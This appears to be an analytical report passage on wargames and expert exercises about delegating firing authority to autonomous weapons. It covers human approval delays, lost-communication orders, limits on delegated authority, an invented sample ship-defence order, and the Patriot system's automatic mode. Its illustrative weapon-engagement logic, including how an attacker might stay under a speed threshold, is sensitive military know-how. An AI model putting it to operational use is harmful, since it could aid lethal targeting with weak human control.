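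Whether players knew the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. The groups did not differ significantly in the kind or average severity of their first responses, in the parts of the network they wanted to attack, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI chose a harder conventional response, which they justified as escalating to de-escalate.

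Neither the general result nor the exception is very secure. With 14 or 15 players in each group, the rough calculation used earlier for the Hoover game gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about 52 percentage points, for a choice that half the players would make. The detectable difference is probably even larger, because players discussed the crisis within their groups and so influenced each other. The exception could be due to chance, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowing about the rival's AI had no effect, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant at the usual 5 percent level would still be about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶).

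The experiment only partly bears on weapon settings, because players could not loosen or tighten them. Their knowledge, or lack of it, concerned AI throughout Purple's national security system, including its intelligence work and the advice given to its leaders. That is very different from knowing that Purple's missiles will fire sooner than Green's. CSIS predicts that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, but this is its analysts' judgement, since none of the players had the opportunity to do so.

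The discussions are more useful here than the statistics. The players were experienced, and those who knew about Purple's AI talked about attacking the systems that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. Players in the other group were willing to slow their own operations to allow time for diplomacy. Neither option exists in the two-navies example, where each side can only keep the approval requirement or loosen it. Attacking those systems isn't necessarily safer, though. CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear rival could trigger an automated launch system, which would be far worse than losing a ship because an officer took ten seconds to approve a shot.

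### How much time does approval take?

The case for removing approval also depends on how much of the delay approval causes. The US Air Force has been timing other parts of the process since April 2025 in a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, programmers build AI tools with help from air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The battle managers then work through simulated battles with and without the tools.

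In the first sprint, AI helped the staff make decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The staff played a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The second sprint, in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon to destroy an identified target. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software needed about eight seconds to produce options and people needed 16 minutes, a 120-fold gain. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, put the gain at 16-fold. The two figures may measure different things, but either one implies that people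 spent most of those 16 minutes on work that a machine could do much faster without any authority to fire.

Human approval is also a weaker check when software produces options faster than people can review them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) states that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one second per solution, a person would need more than 100 minutes to review one tool's output. Battle managers therefore chose from ranked lists, as DefenseScoop observed. They made the final choice, but the software had largely determined which options they considered.

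Some of those options were bad. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave The War Zone the example of matching an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. He therefore expected a human to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that in the third sprint, in September 2025, AI systems generated complete plans in under a minute, whereas people took about 19 minutes. The best system's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the people's plans. But the organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The best system's developers had also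 carefully reorganised all the briefing data for it beforehand. These results therefore don't show that machines are generally twice as good as trained planners at this task.

In May 2026 a successor called MASH combined several tools, so that one suggested what to do about a target, another chose the weapon and a third built the plan. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a battle manager whose team had needed up to an hour for one assignment and could complete five or six with the tools. The team had practised for a week in between, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

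People kept the final decision throughout, but the crews did not choose this. Breaking Defense explains that the Air Force wanted an AI staff officer that drafts plans and makes recommendations, not an AI commander that orders lethal force. Battle managers don't always hold the relevant authority either. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager cannot, for instance, order an action in space or cyberspace, and instead prepares the options for a general. The exercises measured how quickly a staff can bring a decision to the person with authority, and did not change that person's role.

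In a later DASH, the rules of engagement changed during play. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, attributes these changes to the scenario, which the organisers had written to reflect real warfare. The crews had to cope with the new rules, and there is no record of them loosening any themselves.

Preparing options faster both weakens and strengthens the case for removing human approval. Suppose a commander takes one minute to approve an option once it is ready (an invented figure, since the published results don't include one). If people take 16 minutes to prepare the options, the whole process takes 17 minutes, and approval accounts for 6 percent of it. If software prepares them in eight seconds, the process takes 68 seconds. That is 15 times faster with a person still approving the attack, so the force may be able to match a fast opponent without loosening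 engagement authority. But approval now accounts for 88 percent of the total time, so a commander who needs to save another 30 seconds would have to shorten or remove it.

### What would a direct test look like?

To test this, teams would have to choose an autonomy setting before they met the enemy. Some would then face an enemy that fired much sooner than the one other teams faced in an otherwise identical scenario. Communications would have to work in both versions. Players would also need other ways to buy time, such as using software to prepare options. If teams used these first and loosened the setting only when these ran out, removing human approval would be a last resort rather than the natural response to speed.

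Asking each team, before it chose, how likely the enemy was to have already loosened engagement authority would help. If teams kept approval when they expected restraint and loosened when they expected the enemy to loosen, they would be behaving as in a Stag Hunt, and credible evidence of the enemy's restraint might be enough to hold them back. If teams loosened regardless of what they expected, such evidence would do little, and only changing what they stood to gain or lose would stop them.

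## What do players do when communications with the weapon are lost?

A commander facing a faster opponent has little time to approve each shot but can still change the weapon's setting and change it back. Once the link to the weapon fails, nobody can approve a shot, stop one or change the setting. The weapon's behavior then depends on orders it received earlier, and if those orders let it fire, they are a form of standing authority.

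Players therefore have to decide in advance, often before the fighting starts, what a weapon may do if its link is lost. An analyst needs the orders they wrote for that case to find out how much authority they would give the weapon. The published accounts of the three sets of games closest to the subject don't include any such orders. In a ground combat game, the rules determined what happened to robots when the enemy jammed them. In an underwater game, players sent out armed vehicles that were mostly out of contact, and the game didn't specify who authorised their attacks. The designers of a series on uncrewed aircraft asked teams how much autonomy they needed, but the published slides don't include their answers.

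A weapon can lose its link because the enemy jams the signal, a hill blocks it, or the enemy destroys the vehicle that relays it. A commander may also order radio silence because a transmission would reveal the weapon's position. In that case the loss of contact is planned, and the standing orders cover most of the mission.

### Five orders for a weapon out of contact

| Order if the link fails | What it costs | What can go wrong |
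|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission, even if nothing else has changed | The enemy can turn back every weapon by jamming it |
| Stay, but hold fire | Any target the weapon could have hit | The enemy destroys or captures a weapon that doesn't resist |
| Fire only in self-defence | Most targets | The weapon mistakes a radar signal or a warning shot for an attack |
| Continue against approved targets | The chance to cancel | The target has moved, or civilians have arrived |
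| Engage new targets | Human choice of the target | The weapon makes the same mistake repeatedly until it runs out of ammunition or fuel |

Simple versions of the first order, to turn back, already exist. The military magazine Coffee or Die describes a small US Army scouting drone that stores its handlers' location and flies back to them if it loses the connection. The scouts lose little when this happens, because they can send the drone out again. But if an armed underwater vehicle has spent days getting into position, turning back could waste the whole deployment.

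The last order gives the machine full engagement authority, and the first two give it none. The self-defence order gives it authority over anything it classes as an attacker. An order to continue against approved targets is harder to classify because a person has chosen the target, but the weapon must still judge whether the object it detects is that target. That judgement is easy for a bridge, but it may be most of the decision to engage a truck that was parked somewhere an hour ago.

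An enemy with a jammer can choose when a weapon's order for lost communications takes effect. If the order is to return, jamming protects the enemy about as well as a missile battery would. If the order is to engage new targets, jamming makes the weapon more dangerous to anyone nearby. That might discourage an enemy from jamming, but an enemy or a broken antenna can then loosen the weapon's engagement authority at a moment its owners did not choose.

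Analysts often treat jamming as the main reason to build fully autonomous weapons. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a policy study from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers them necessary for the American defence of Taiwan because communications there could become impossible. The weapons would then have to apply the laws of war and the rules of engagement by themselves. But the study predicts that American leaders would probably not let them attack freely during a Chinese blockade, which it considers China's most likely strategy. Because of the risk of escalation, it expects leaders to limit them to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced mines. If that is right, political leaders may refuse to grant standing authority even when lost communications create a military case for it.

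### A ceasefire ten minutes away

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy an artillery battery. Flying at 180 km/h, the drone loses its communications link 30 km, or ten minutes, from the target area. Headquarters knows that a ceasefire has just begun there but cannot send the drone new orders.

If the drone's order is to return, it turns back and nobody in the area sees it. This is the best outcome, but only because of the ceasefire. Without the ceasefire, a radio fault would have stopped the drone from destroying an enemy battery.

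If a drone that has lost communications has to hold fire, it still arrives and circles. The soldiers below see an armed drone overhead minutes after the ceasefire was supposed to start and cannot know that it won't fire. They may shoot it down, and the ceasefire terms may forbid the flight anyway.

Allowing the drone to fire in self-defence is much worse here, although it sounds nearly as cautious. The drone's arrival may provoke the shot that allows it to fire back, and each side can then accuse the other of breaking the ceasefire. Because the drone has no crew to protect, firing back would risk a return to war just to save the aircraft.

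A drone with orders to continue against approved targets destroys the battery ten minutes into the ceasefire, although the approval made sense when the commander gave it. Headquarters at least knows what the drone is about to attack. If headquarters can contact the other side, it can use the ten minutes to warn the battery's crew to leave.

If the drone is authorized to engage new targets, headquarters can warn the other side that it is coming but can't tell them what it will hit. The drone might destroy the battery and then search for another target. Soldiers who have come out of cover because of the ceasefire would be easier to find than they were an hour earlier.

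A commander has to write the order without knowing whether there will be a ceasefire, so the case alone doesn't show that returning is the better order. Let *q* be the probability that the commander would no longer want the strike by the time the weapon attacks. Suppose a wanted strike is worth 1, an unwanted strike is worth −9, and returning is worth 0. Continuing is then the better order only if 1 − *q* is greater than 9*q*, so *q* must be below 10 percent.

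The probability that the strike has become unwanted usually rises with time out of contact. If there is a 1 percent chance of such a change each day, the probability is less than 0.01 percent after ten minutes but passes 10 percent during the eleventh day (1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.105). On these invented numbers, the order to continue is reasonable for a drone that has been silent for ten minutes but unreasonable for an underwater vehicle that has been silent for two weeks. The daily figure also depends on events. During ceasefire talks, 1 percent would be far too low. But if the enemy has started jamming because it is about to attack, the commander probably wants the strike even more than before.

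### Jammed robots in a ground battle

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two games that RAND used to test how robots that depend on a communications link would fare in battle. The games were between American and Russian forces of about company size. RAND changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop wargame to include robotic combat vehicles and countermeasures against them, such as jamming.

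Wallace and Mills (2021), who both worked on robotic vehicles for the US Army, describe the set-up in more detail in *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations*. In the scenario, set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, an American rifle company with light and medium robots and some drones attacked an enemy company in covered positions. In the first game, people operated the robots remotely from control vehicles. A control vehicle could handle only two robots at a time, needed a direct line of sight to them, and could not control them under electronic attack. Keller (2021), in a short report on the game for the trade magazine *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, points out that knocking out the crewed control vehicle also effectively disables its robots.

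These rules made it hard to gather many robots for one attack. To use six robots, a player needed three control vehicles, all with a clear view. If the enemy had a 20 percent chance of cutting off each control vehicle (an invented figure), the player would have only a 51 percent chance of keeping all six under control. One jammer that covered the whole area could stop all six at once.

In the second game, the robots could find, identify and attack targets on their own. The remotely operated robots had done worse than both these autonomous robots and crewed vehicles because an opponent could easily exploit their weaknesses.

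RAND replaced one kind of robot with the other between games, so the change in autonomy was part of the design, like the machine controller in the CSBA games, rather than the players' choice. The rules also determined when a link failed and how many robots one vehicle could control. The players chose how to use the robots. They sent them ahead as armed scouts and often deliberately as bait, and they changed their tactics as they discussed what each type could and couldn't do. These choices show that players were willing to risk machines in place of soldiers, but they are little evidence about engagement authority, since a robot can serve as bait without firing.

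Wallace and Mills call the outcome little more than a foregone conclusion. They had a reason to play it down, because they wanted the Army to start using remotely operated robots without waiting for full autonomy. But the rules did favor the autonomous robots. The enemy could jam the other set, while the autonomous set, in a RAND phrase they quote, "never failed to do what the players wanted". Players have no reason to hold back an autonomous robot that never attacks the wrong target. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of not needing a communications link when autonomy works perfectly, but it cannot show whether a commander would accept a robot that sometimes shoots at the wrong vehicle. The players did discuss which limitations engineers would have to fix before commanders were likely to accept such systems.

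A small change to the first game would have produced evidence about standing authority. Players could have written an order for each robot before the battle, telling it to stop, drive back or return fire if it lost contact. They would then have had to weigh losing the use of a robot against the risk that it might fire at the wrong people.

### Underwater vehicles near Taiwan

Radio hardly works under water, so a submerged vehicle is out of contact most of the time even without enemy interference. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran a two-day game about such vehicles in November 2025. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports what happened, with contributions from players and a member of the control team. Albacore, which makes underwater vehicles, paid for the game and gave technical advice but had no part in writing the report.

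A Blue team played the US military and a Red team played China, while a control team adjudicated and spoke for other countries. The participants were former American military, intelligence and defence officials, scholars, and people from industry. The designers assumed that the vehicles were controlled by AI and had to stay submerged and avoid detection near their targets. The vehicles therefore relied heavily on mission plans and actions programmed in advance, and their operators recovered much of the data after the mission.

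In the first turn, China put Taiwan under an air and sea quarantine, and Blue sent vehicles into the area to watch. In the second, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship, then exploded and sank, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater vehicle. Red assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan. Blue used its vehicles for more surveillance and some work against mines. In the third turn, with fighting under way around the island, swarms of American vehicles sank Chinese surface ships in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan. The vehicles did badly in the Taiwan Strait, where China destroyed them faster than replacements could arrive.

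Blue used armed vehicles that relied on advance programming, and they sank ships in the game. But Garlauskas states that the game "did not explore the specifics" of authorising individual autonomous attacks. Blue may have meant the vehicles to attack any Chinese warship in the Luzon Strait, or meant an officer to approve targets whenever a vehicle came up to communicate. Perhaps nobody raised the question. Players can evidently plan an attack by machines that are out of contact without deciding who has engagement authority.

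Blue used underwater vehicles partly to avoid risking its few attack submarines at the northern end of the Taiwan Strait, a reason unrelated to speed or jamming. The vehicles became the main American force contesting Chinese control there. A submarine on silent patrol is often out of contact too, and its captain acts on orders received earlier, but the captain can see that the situation has changed and decide not to fire. By sending vehicles instead, Blue removed the person who would have interpreted those orders on the spot. The players seem to have discussed this as a choice of equipment, though it also affected whether a person or a machine would decide to fire.

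The timing loosely fits the Belfer Center's prediction. During the blockade, Blue kept to surveillance and mine work, and the reported swarm attacks came only after the conflict had grown. But this was one team in one game, and its leader said the team held back because of worries about attribution, proportionality and allies, not doubts about autonomy. The sunk frigate also complicates the comparison, since the report does not identify who attacked it.

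The analysis after the game warns more explicitly that American restrictions on autonomous lethal force might be difficult to satisfy if the vehicle cannot communicate with someone authorized to release the weapon, and that having a contractor operate the vehicle might not help. (The analysis dates from March 2026, before the presidential memorandum that ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive.) International law on mines could also require limits on where such vehicles operate and notice to third parties.

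Even with permission, the vehicles might choose targets poorly. A mast about one metre high is often useless in swells of one to two metres, and identifying a ship more than a few nautical miles away is difficult. Sound sensors on a single small vehicle measure direction and distance poorly. The battery allows only a short dash at high speed, so the vehicle has to be close before attacking. Ordering it to engage new targets in waters full of merchant ships would therefore be much riskier than giving the same order to a drone with a good camera over an empty sea.

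Two suggested future uses of the vehicles need different kinds of authority. One is as a movable minefield in waters that enemy ships must cross, which suits an order given in advance. The other is to shadow important Chinese merchant ships, let Beijing know they are at risk, and sink them later if necessary. This works as a threat only if someone can decide after the vehicles have left whether to carry it out. The vehicles would have to come up for orders and risk detection, or leave with conditions under which they could sink a civilian ship on their own.

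### Uncrewed aircraft and the price of keeping the link

In July 2023 the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, ran one of its several games about uncrewed aircraft that fight alongside crewed ones. Three Blue teams planned air operations to defend Taiwan in 2030, while a Red team looked for weaknesses and developed countermeasures. Each Blue team had to determine the command and control arrangements and the autonomy it needed, according to the slides in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations* (2024). The slides show which aircraft the teams picked and how they used them, but not the level of autonomy or any orders for what the aircraft should do if communications were lost.

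Losing contact matters more for some of the jobs that teams gave the aircraft than for others. Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024) lists sensors, decoys, jammers and weapon launchers. In the first two days of the campaign, the teams sent large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft ahead to confuse Chinese air defences, use up their missiles and provoke them into revealing themselves. A decoy that loses its link can keep flying its route and drawing fire without engagement authority, but a weapon launcher needs that authority to fire and otherwise comes home with its missiles. A team could avoid much of this dilemma by giving unarmed jobs to the aircraft most likely to lose contact, though uncrewed aircraft also joined the attacks that followed the first wave.

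Players can also commit resources to keeping the link. In a Mitchell workshop described in Aviation Week's *Public Workshop Illuminates Secrecy-Shrouded CCA Roles*, teams of operators and engineers wanted 70 uncrewed aircraft for an attack on ships, including 10 to relay communications and conduct surveillance. Some of those 10 would have been useful even with perfect communications, but the request suggests that these players thought contact was worth committing aircraft to. If relays keep a person in touch with the other 60 aircraft, the commander has less need to decide in advance what they may attack on their own authority.

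Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* reports that the institute favours using uncrewed aircraft independently and not just "tethered" to crewed ones. This preference concerns where the aircraft fly, not whether they have standing authority to fire. An uncrewed aircraft hundreds of kilometres from the nearest fighter can still wait for a person's approval through a relay, and one flying beside a fighter could have permission to fire by itself.

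A future game in this series could record the missing choice with little extra work. Each team would write a lost-link order for every type of aircraft in its plan and state how many aircraft it would give up to keep the link working. The Red team could then jam some of the links, and umpires could introduce a ceasefire in some runs and an enemy attack in others. Teams would be bound by their written orders, and their orders for the next move would show whether they regretted them.

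## What limits do players put on the authority they hand over?

A commander who lets a weapon fire by itself can still restrict what it fires at, where, for how long and how often. The CAPTOR mine had no human supervision, but its designers restricted it to submarines. A supervised weapon that may attack any vehicle in a city arguably has more authority, although its supervision setting is nominally tighter. Players can therefore loosen authority without changing the recorded setting, for example by extending a "human on the loop" permission from two hours to two days.

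Few players have had the chance to limit the authority they hand over. Teams in the Hoover game could combine auto-fire with an order to hold fire unless fired upon. CSBA's players set a place and time for each task, but they were assigning forces, not authorising shots. The exercises that examined limits most directly came from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Participants judged how much autonomy was acceptable under conditions the organisers had set, but did not write their own orders.

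### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish controls on the weapon, controls on the environment, and controls through human supervision. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, developed this scheme with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). At a workshop in June 2019, experts tried combinations of controls on invented cases on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination suited them all. The table sorts the limits a player might set into these three types.

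| Limit | What it controls | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Weapon | Sensors that can tell one type from another |
| Area | Weapon | Accurate navigation |
| Duration | Weapon | How quickly the surroundings change |
| Number of shots | Weapon | A reliable count (it caps the harm but doesn't improve the choice of target) |
| Defensive use only | Weapon | A definition of "attack" that a sensor can measure |
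| No civilians present | Environment | People who keep civilians out or notice their arrival |
| Decision returns to a person | Supervision | A working link, an alert person and enough time |

Limits on the weapon still apply when nobody is supervising it, but they only cover what a sensor can detect. A sensor can recognize a tank by its distinctive shape and heat signature, but it may not be able to distinguish a soldier who has just surrendered from one who is still fighting. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think weapons aimed at people probably need close human involvement in all circumstances, while weapons aimed at objects might do without supervision in a few narrow cases.

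A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships to stay out, and an army can put up barriers and signs. Someone has to enforce these restrictions, which is hard in a town.

Supervision is the weakest control when an attack is very fast. For a ship facing many missiles at once, Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to make up for what a supervisor can't do. Long quiet periods are a problem too. Boulanin and colleagues quote a description of work with the Patriot air defence system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervision also takes a lot of people. A formula they cite from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer, so an uncrewed boat with two weapons would need four people.

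One kind of limit can partly replace another. A team that gives up supervision but shrinks the permitted area from 50 km to 2 km may have handed over less authority than before. An analyst who records only the change in supervision would count this as loosening.

### What UNIDIR's participants would accept

*Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) summarises six regional exercises that UNIDIR held between September 2020 and June 2021. The 198 participants were technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited the others independently.

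All four scenarios were set on land in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were in it, whether its location was known, and how much danger the attack posed to civilians and civilian buildings. UNIDIR divided the attack into five steps: find the target, fix and track it, make final checks on risk and legality, engage, and assess the result. For each step, participants chose full direct control, human in the loop, human on the loop or human out of the loop, first without a scenario and then in each of the four.

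Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts judged what would bring an advantage, and lawyers judged what was legal. So a lawyer and an officer who chose different settings did not necessarily disagree.

Few participants chose full direct control or no human involvement across the steps. They were most willing to accept autonomy in finding and tracking targets, though lawyers preferred a human in the loop when civilians were at greater risk. For the final checks in those cases, lawyers leaned towards full direct control, while technical and military experts would also consider a human in the loop. All three groups accepted looser control when the risk was lower. Participants' views varied most on how much human control to keep when assessing the result.

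Engagement generally required the strictest control. The exception was an attack on a target in a known location with little or no risk to civilians, where opinions split almost equally among the four options. If about a quarter chose each, roughly half were willing to let the machine fire without a person's approval. That would be far more permissive than anything reported from the Hoover game.

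But the wording of the steps may exaggerate the difference. UNIDIR put the final checks before the engage step, so a participant could want a person to make those checks and then leave the firing to the machine. The person making the checks would then keep most of the engagement authority. Persi Paoli and colleagues don't report how individual participants combined their answers for the two steps.

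It is also hard to tell which condition made participants more permissive. The scenarios varied at least five conditions with two options each, enough for 32 combinations (2⁵), and UNIDIR used four of them. A known location and a low risk to civilians may each matter, or one may account for nearly all of the effect.

Some of the military experts saw the ability to operate without a communications link as an important advantage of autonomy, while others worried that a commander would lose track of the weapon and be unable to intervene. The lawyers who accepted human approval or supervision in place of direct control assumed that the link would keep working.

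The participants had no opponent. They were not told what the enemy could do or what forces their own side had, and some considered this information essential. Nobody lost a ship by taking too long to approve a shot, so caution carried no penalty. The exercises are therefore evidence of what experts find acceptable after calm discussion, but we can infer little from them about what commanders would allow in a losing battle. UNIDIR also collected the scores to stimulate discussion, not for statistical analysis. Because the exercises were meant to inform international negotiations, some government nominees may have been defending a national position.

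### Exercises linked to the UN talks since 2024

UNIDIR has since prepared a much larger set of scenarios. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) contains 29 for a war between two invented states, including 11 at sea, and more for a conflict with an armed group (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). One suggested aim is to "explore delegation thresholds". After participants analyse a scenario, the facilitator changes conditions such as the presence of civilians or the quality of communications, and the participants reconsider their conclusions. The facilitator should record every change to the rules of engagement or to the delegation, which would give analysts the before-and-after record that most games lack. The basic procedure still has no opposing team.

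Delegates to the UN talks could try these scenarios at four 90-minute workshops in Geneva between 31 August and 3 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the workshops but no results. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes data from another recent tabletop exercise, but that one covered procurement and the assurances states want for military AI.

The talks have produced a list of limits much like the one in the table. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the group of government experts, proposes that states restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The draft aims to minimise the likelihood of harming civilians or civilian objects, whereas the ICRC wants autonomous weapons used only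 where none are present.

The draft contains no numbers and is not law. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a conference in November 2026 failed to launch treaty negotiations and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. For now, each armed force has to set its own limits on shots or hours.

### Recording permissions before the action

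Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write these decisions down in an "advance control directive", a detailed form of standing authority. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. The military version is for weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that a person stops paying attention.

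A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down a missile attack or speeding up weeks of underwater patrol so that people could follow each decision. They would then set the conditions under which the machine may act. The directive would also cover the weapon's capabilities, the expected terrain and weather, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, lines of responsibility, safety procedures and the records the machine must keep. Devitt suggests that the commander who signs it should know the system intimately, and that a more senior commander should understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility.

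Advance care directives have helped some patients, but Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because illness rarely develops as the patient imagined. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt responds that a machine's functions can be restricted to those for which planning works, and that the machine won't depart from what the commander authorised.

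That obedience is also a weakness. A doctor can talk to the family when a patient's instructions don't fit the situation, but in the earlier ceasefire example, the drone with orders to continue destroyed the battery because its commander had authorised it to. The commander's signature also counts for less if the commander was poorly informed. Devitt compares this with a patient whose consent is undermined by misleading information.

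Devitt offers a method for setting limits but leaves the limits themselves to each country. The written directive would be useful in a wargame even if it worked badly in war, because analysts could compare the versions a team signed in successive moves.

### A sample order for a ship's defence system

The order below is an invented example of the permissions such a directive might contain. Its numbers describe no real system.

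1. **Targets:** The system may fire by itself at flying objects faster than 200 metres per second and at boats faster than 15 metres per second.
2. **Defensive use:** The object must be approaching on a course that passes within 300 metres of the ship.
3. **Area:** Flying objects must be within 10 km of the ship, and boats within 500 metres.
4. **Duration:** The permission expires two hours after the captain activates it.
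5. **Shots:** The system may fire two interceptors at each flying object, up to eight in total, and one burst of gunfire at each boat, up to three in total.
6. **Civilians:** The system may not fire at a boat if another vessel is in the line of fire within 2 km of the ship.
7. **Return to a person:** If any limit prevents automatic fire, an officer decides. If the officer doesn't respond, the system holds fire.

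Radar detects a missile 9 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. It meets every condition, and the system fires. The conditions exclude an airliner at cruising height, which is fast enough but will pass about 10 km overhead. However, a friendly jet flying low over the ship at 250 metres per second would meet them, so the order needs another condition to exclude friendly aircraft.

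The limit on shots is meant to contain a malfunction, but it causes trouble if eight missiles arrive together. If the system fires in pairs, it uses all eight interceptors on the first four missiles and leaves the other four to the officer. If firing all eight takes 10 seconds, the officer has 20 seconds left, enough for only two approvals at 10 seconds each, even if the interceptors need no time to reach their targets. Nothing is fired at the other two missiles. Firing one interceptor at each missile would have covered all eight, but the order doesn't require that.

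A boat 400 metres away is heading for the ship at 20 metres per second and will reach it in 20 seconds. The order allows the system to fire based on the boat's speed, course and distance, but the commander wants to know whether the boat is attacking. A militia crew that plans to frighten the sailors and turn away at 100 metres looks the same on radar as a crew carrying explosives.

Changing the speed limit doesn't solve this. A lower limit would expose more harmless boats to automatic fire, and an attacker who knew the current limit could approach at 14 metres per second without being fired on automatically. More warning time would help. If the crew challenged the boat by radio and loudspeaker at 1,000 metres, they would have 50 seconds to see how it reacted, and a boat that kept coming would be much more likely to be hostile.

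Now a fishing vessel is in the line of fire, 300 metres behind the fast boat, and bullets that miss the boat could hit the vessel. The sixth condition stops automatic fire, so the officer has to decide whether to shoot. If that takes 10 seconds, the boat is only 200 metres away by then. An officer busy with a missile may not answer at all, in which case the system holds fire and the boat reaches the ship. If the order instead let the system fire when nobody responded, it could kill the fishing crew. The commander has to choose between these risks in advance, whatever numbers the order uses.

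The condition works only if the radar shows two separate vessels. A small wooden hull behind a fast boat and its spray may not show up separately, and then the system fires as if the fishing crew weren't there. An enemy who learned of the condition could also send attack boats in among fishing vessels, so that one hurried officer would have to decide whether to fire instead of the gun firing automatically.

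## Once players have delegated, do they take control back?

Permission for automatic fire may come with an expiry time, like the two-hour limit in the sample order above. Without one, the permission lasts until somebody changes the setting, and a common worry is that nobody will. No published wargame appears to have tested whether this happens. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where American commanders restricted an air defence system within days after it killed a friendly crew.

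### What a test would need

Testing whether players take control back requires a team whose weapon is already on a loosened setting, an event that gives the team a reason to tighten it, an explicit chance to do so, and a record of what the team chose. A team that leaves the setting loose may be reluctant to change it, or it may have judged that automatic fire is still the best choice. To show reluctance, an analyst also has to know what similar teams would choose in the same situation if they had not started with a loose setting.

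The second move of the Hoover game gives players a strong reason to tighten control over the weapon. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the new defence system opens fire on militia boats and causes significant Chinese casualties. The organisers told every team that the system had not performed as intended. But the list of possible responses, which includes military action, diplomacy, sanctions and cyber operations, has no option to change the weapon's firing mode. Many teams also had no decision of their own to reverse, because in the scenario the President decides to use the weapon whatever the team recommended.

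Teams also described their plans in their own words, and some may have written that the ships should return to manual control. Lamparth and colleagues don't report how many did. A count would probably understate how many teams wanted this, since players given a form tend to answer its questions rather than raise other points.

In their study, teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 94 percent probability of choosing them in the second, compared with 65 percent for teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions. This doesn't show that settings persist, because the researchers classed auto-fire, manual firing control and full human control all as aggressive. A team that wanted to go from auto-fire to full human control would count as aggressive in both moves.

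The other games offer even less evidence on whether players take control back. In Keating's session, the groups had kept a person in the loop, so they had no delegated authority to take back. Players in the CSBA games, the ground battle run by Tarraf and colleagues, and UNIDIR's exercises had no weapon setting they could tighten.

A game in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) may have come closest to testing whether players take control back. Its players put their systems on different autonomy settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. They could evidently choose the settings, and they had a reason to tighten them because autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation. But RAND's summary of the findings doesn't cover whether anyone did.

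### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how crews used them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years.

When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to direct each engagement. The Army then came to rely on that mode.

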